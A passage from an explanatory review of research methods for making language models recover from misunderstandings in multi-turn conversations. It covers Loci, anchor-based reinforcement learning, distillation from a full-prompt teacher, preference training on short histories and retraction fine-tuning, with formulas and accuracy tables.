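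Restarting takes fewer extra interactions when the user has less to repeat. In dialogues about bookings, where the assistant could ask directly for each requirement, restarting took 3.2 interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Dropping suspected constraints without asking took even fewer in these dialogues, because the assistant could easily recover anything it had dropped by mistake.

Loci comes closer to weighing individual pieces of the history than clearing or rebuilding does, and its test penalises dropping sound constraints, since the assistant has to ask about them again. But it needs a complete list of things the user might want, which exists for flights and hotels but not for an essay or a research question. It also starts only after a visible failure, such as a rejected answer, so it does nothing about a wrong answer that the user accepts. It gives every rejected option a probability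 of zero, so if a user wrongly rejects a right answer, Loci will look for a misunderstanding that never happened and can't return to the right answer.

### Training with the full prompt as a standard

Training costs more at first but adds no extra steps to a conversation. The method that Chen and colleagues developed, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors, uses the model's behaviour on the complete problem as a standard for its last reply in a conversation:

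1. The researchers split school mathematics problems into pieces and record the model's conversations about them.
2. They keep only conversations after which the model is less accurate than it would be with all the information in one message.
3. For each of these, the model writes a group of G different final replies.
4. A program gives each reply a reward.
5. Training makes replies with an above-average reward for their group more likely, and the others less likely.

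The reward has two parts:

reward = V + S / G

V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. S measures how natural the reply would look to the original model if it had read the complete problem in a single message. For a reply of n words, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to those words:

S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

A three-word reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has S = 0.36^(1/3), or 0.71. If it is right and the group has eight replies, its reward is 1 + 0.71/8, or about 1.09. In the physical therapy example, a reply that subtracts an insurance payment would get a low S, because the complete problem mentions no insurance. Dividing S by the group size, G, keeps S from outweighing correctness. Every right reply scores above the group's average as long as at least one reply is wrong.

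The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only V, and after training with both parts.

| Model | Facts added: before | Facts added: V only | Facts added: V and S | Numbers corrected: before | Numbers corrected: V only | Numbers corrected: V and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
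| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding right answers at the end of difficult conversations. The anchor adds about 6 points on average when the user supplies facts gradually, but less than 1 point when the user corrects false numbers. Training on mathematics also raised programming scores, most for Qwen3-4B, which rose from 37.0% to 55.2%.

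The second step of the procedure removes conversations in which the history was harmless or useful, so training could teach the model to ignore everything it has said. Chen and colleagues checked for this by rating similarity again. After training, final replies still closely resembled the previous reply in conversations that the original model had finished correctly, and resembled it less in those it had finished wrongly, which is decent evidence of better judgement. But no test had the user object to a right answer without offering new information, so it's unknown whether the training makes models easier to talk out of right answers.

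Lin and colleagues, whose neutral-reply control had traced most of the sharded loss to the model's own words, use the complete problem in a more detailed way. They make two copies of the model. The student reads the sharded conversation, including its own early guesses, and writes a final answer. The teacher, whose parameters never change, reads the complete problem. At each word of the student's answer, both copies give probabilities for the next word, and training reduces the difference between them:

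difference = Σ P_student(word) × ln[P_student(word) / P_teacher(word)]

Suppose the student gives "600" a probability of 0.7 and "3000" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The difference is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3), or about 1.03, and it would be zero if their probabilities matched. The comparison covers only the final answer, because the student wrote its earlier replies before the later facts were available.

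After training on about 6,000 mathematics conversations, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sharded mathematics rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. Its average on five other kinds of sharded task rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Without training, a prompt to reset before answering raised its accuracy on sharded mathematics only to 72.8%, and a prompt to wait until the information was complete raised it only to 67.0%. Training improved sharded mathematics less in other models, by 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and under 2 for Qwen3-4B.

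The training also made the model much more resistant to a wrong answer planted as its own, raising accuracy in that test from 33.0% to 89.3%. But all the planted answers were wrong, so a model that ignored every earlier reply would have done just as well. Lin and colleagues therefore added a small test in which the model needed information from an earlier assistant message. It scored 82.5%, the same as on the original problems, so it had not simply learned to ignore its replies. They call this a narrow check, and it is still unclear how the model weighs helpful and misleading replies in ordinary conversations. Neither method can teach a model to solve a problem that it fails even with the complete prompt.

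### Training on pairs of actions

The agents that Wan and colleagues studied have no complete prompt to serve as a standard, because information arrives as they act. The researchers compare long and short histories instead. At each step, the model proposes one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the recent part. The agent carries out the action from the long history, which tends to lead it into the repetitive situations that the training is meant to address. If the two actions differ, the pair becomes a training example, with the short-history action as the preferred one. The model sees only the short history during training, and the loss for each pair is:

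loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new P / old P of the preferred action) − ln(new P / old P of the rejected action)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than in the original model.

This method takes few resources because nobody has to judge which action was better, and training changes only 0.4% of the parameters. But without that judgment, the model learns to avoid the action that followed the long history even when that history contained a useful fact and led to the better action. The method relies on short histories leading to better actions on average. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the average score from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores hardly changed, going from 59.2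 to 59.8 with clearing and from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history. Wan and colleagues did not report separately how often the trained agents abandoned a plan that was working.

### Instructions and training for retractions

Park and colleagues did test both sides. They withdrew a piece of evidence, gave five models various instructions, and then repeated the question. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the selection task, the stories and the two sets of logic problems when the models answered directly.

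| Instruction | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the remaining evidence | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Check the previous answer | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Judge independently | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Be accurate | +1.4 | −1.7 |

Telling models to judge by the remaining evidence helped both when the answer should change and when it should stay, so it seems to have improved their judgement slightly. Asking them to check the previous answer made them a little more likely to keep it, whether or not they should. Even the best instruction did not help on every task. When the answer should stay, it raised accuracy by at most 8.6 points, on the selection task, and lowered it by 0.8 points on the FOLIO logic problems.

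Fine-tuning on retractions helped far more. Park and colleagues trained the same five models separately on each task, using equal numbers of cases where the answer should stay the same and cases where it should change. On new problems of the same kind, average accuracy rose by 32 to 53 percentage points where the answer should stay and by 2 to 45 points where it should change. On the selection task, training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 17.1% to 99.8% where the answer should stay and left it at 100% where the answer should change. If training had only made the model less likely to change its answers, accuracy would have fallen in the cases that required a change.

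The skill transferred poorly to other tasks. On FOLIO, models trained only on the selection task gained an average of 6.0 points on answers that should stay but lost 3.6 on those that should change. Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 and lost 12.4, which looks more like a general preference for keeping answers than better reasoning about evidence. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy on both kinds of answer. Average results were better on the bAbI stories, with gains of 5.8 points on answers that should stay and 5.1 on those that should change, and on the ProofWriter logic problems, with gains of 2.0 and 2.6. Training on many kinds of retraction might transfer better, but it requires problems with known answers both before and after the evidence is withdrawn, which ordinary conversations rarely provide.
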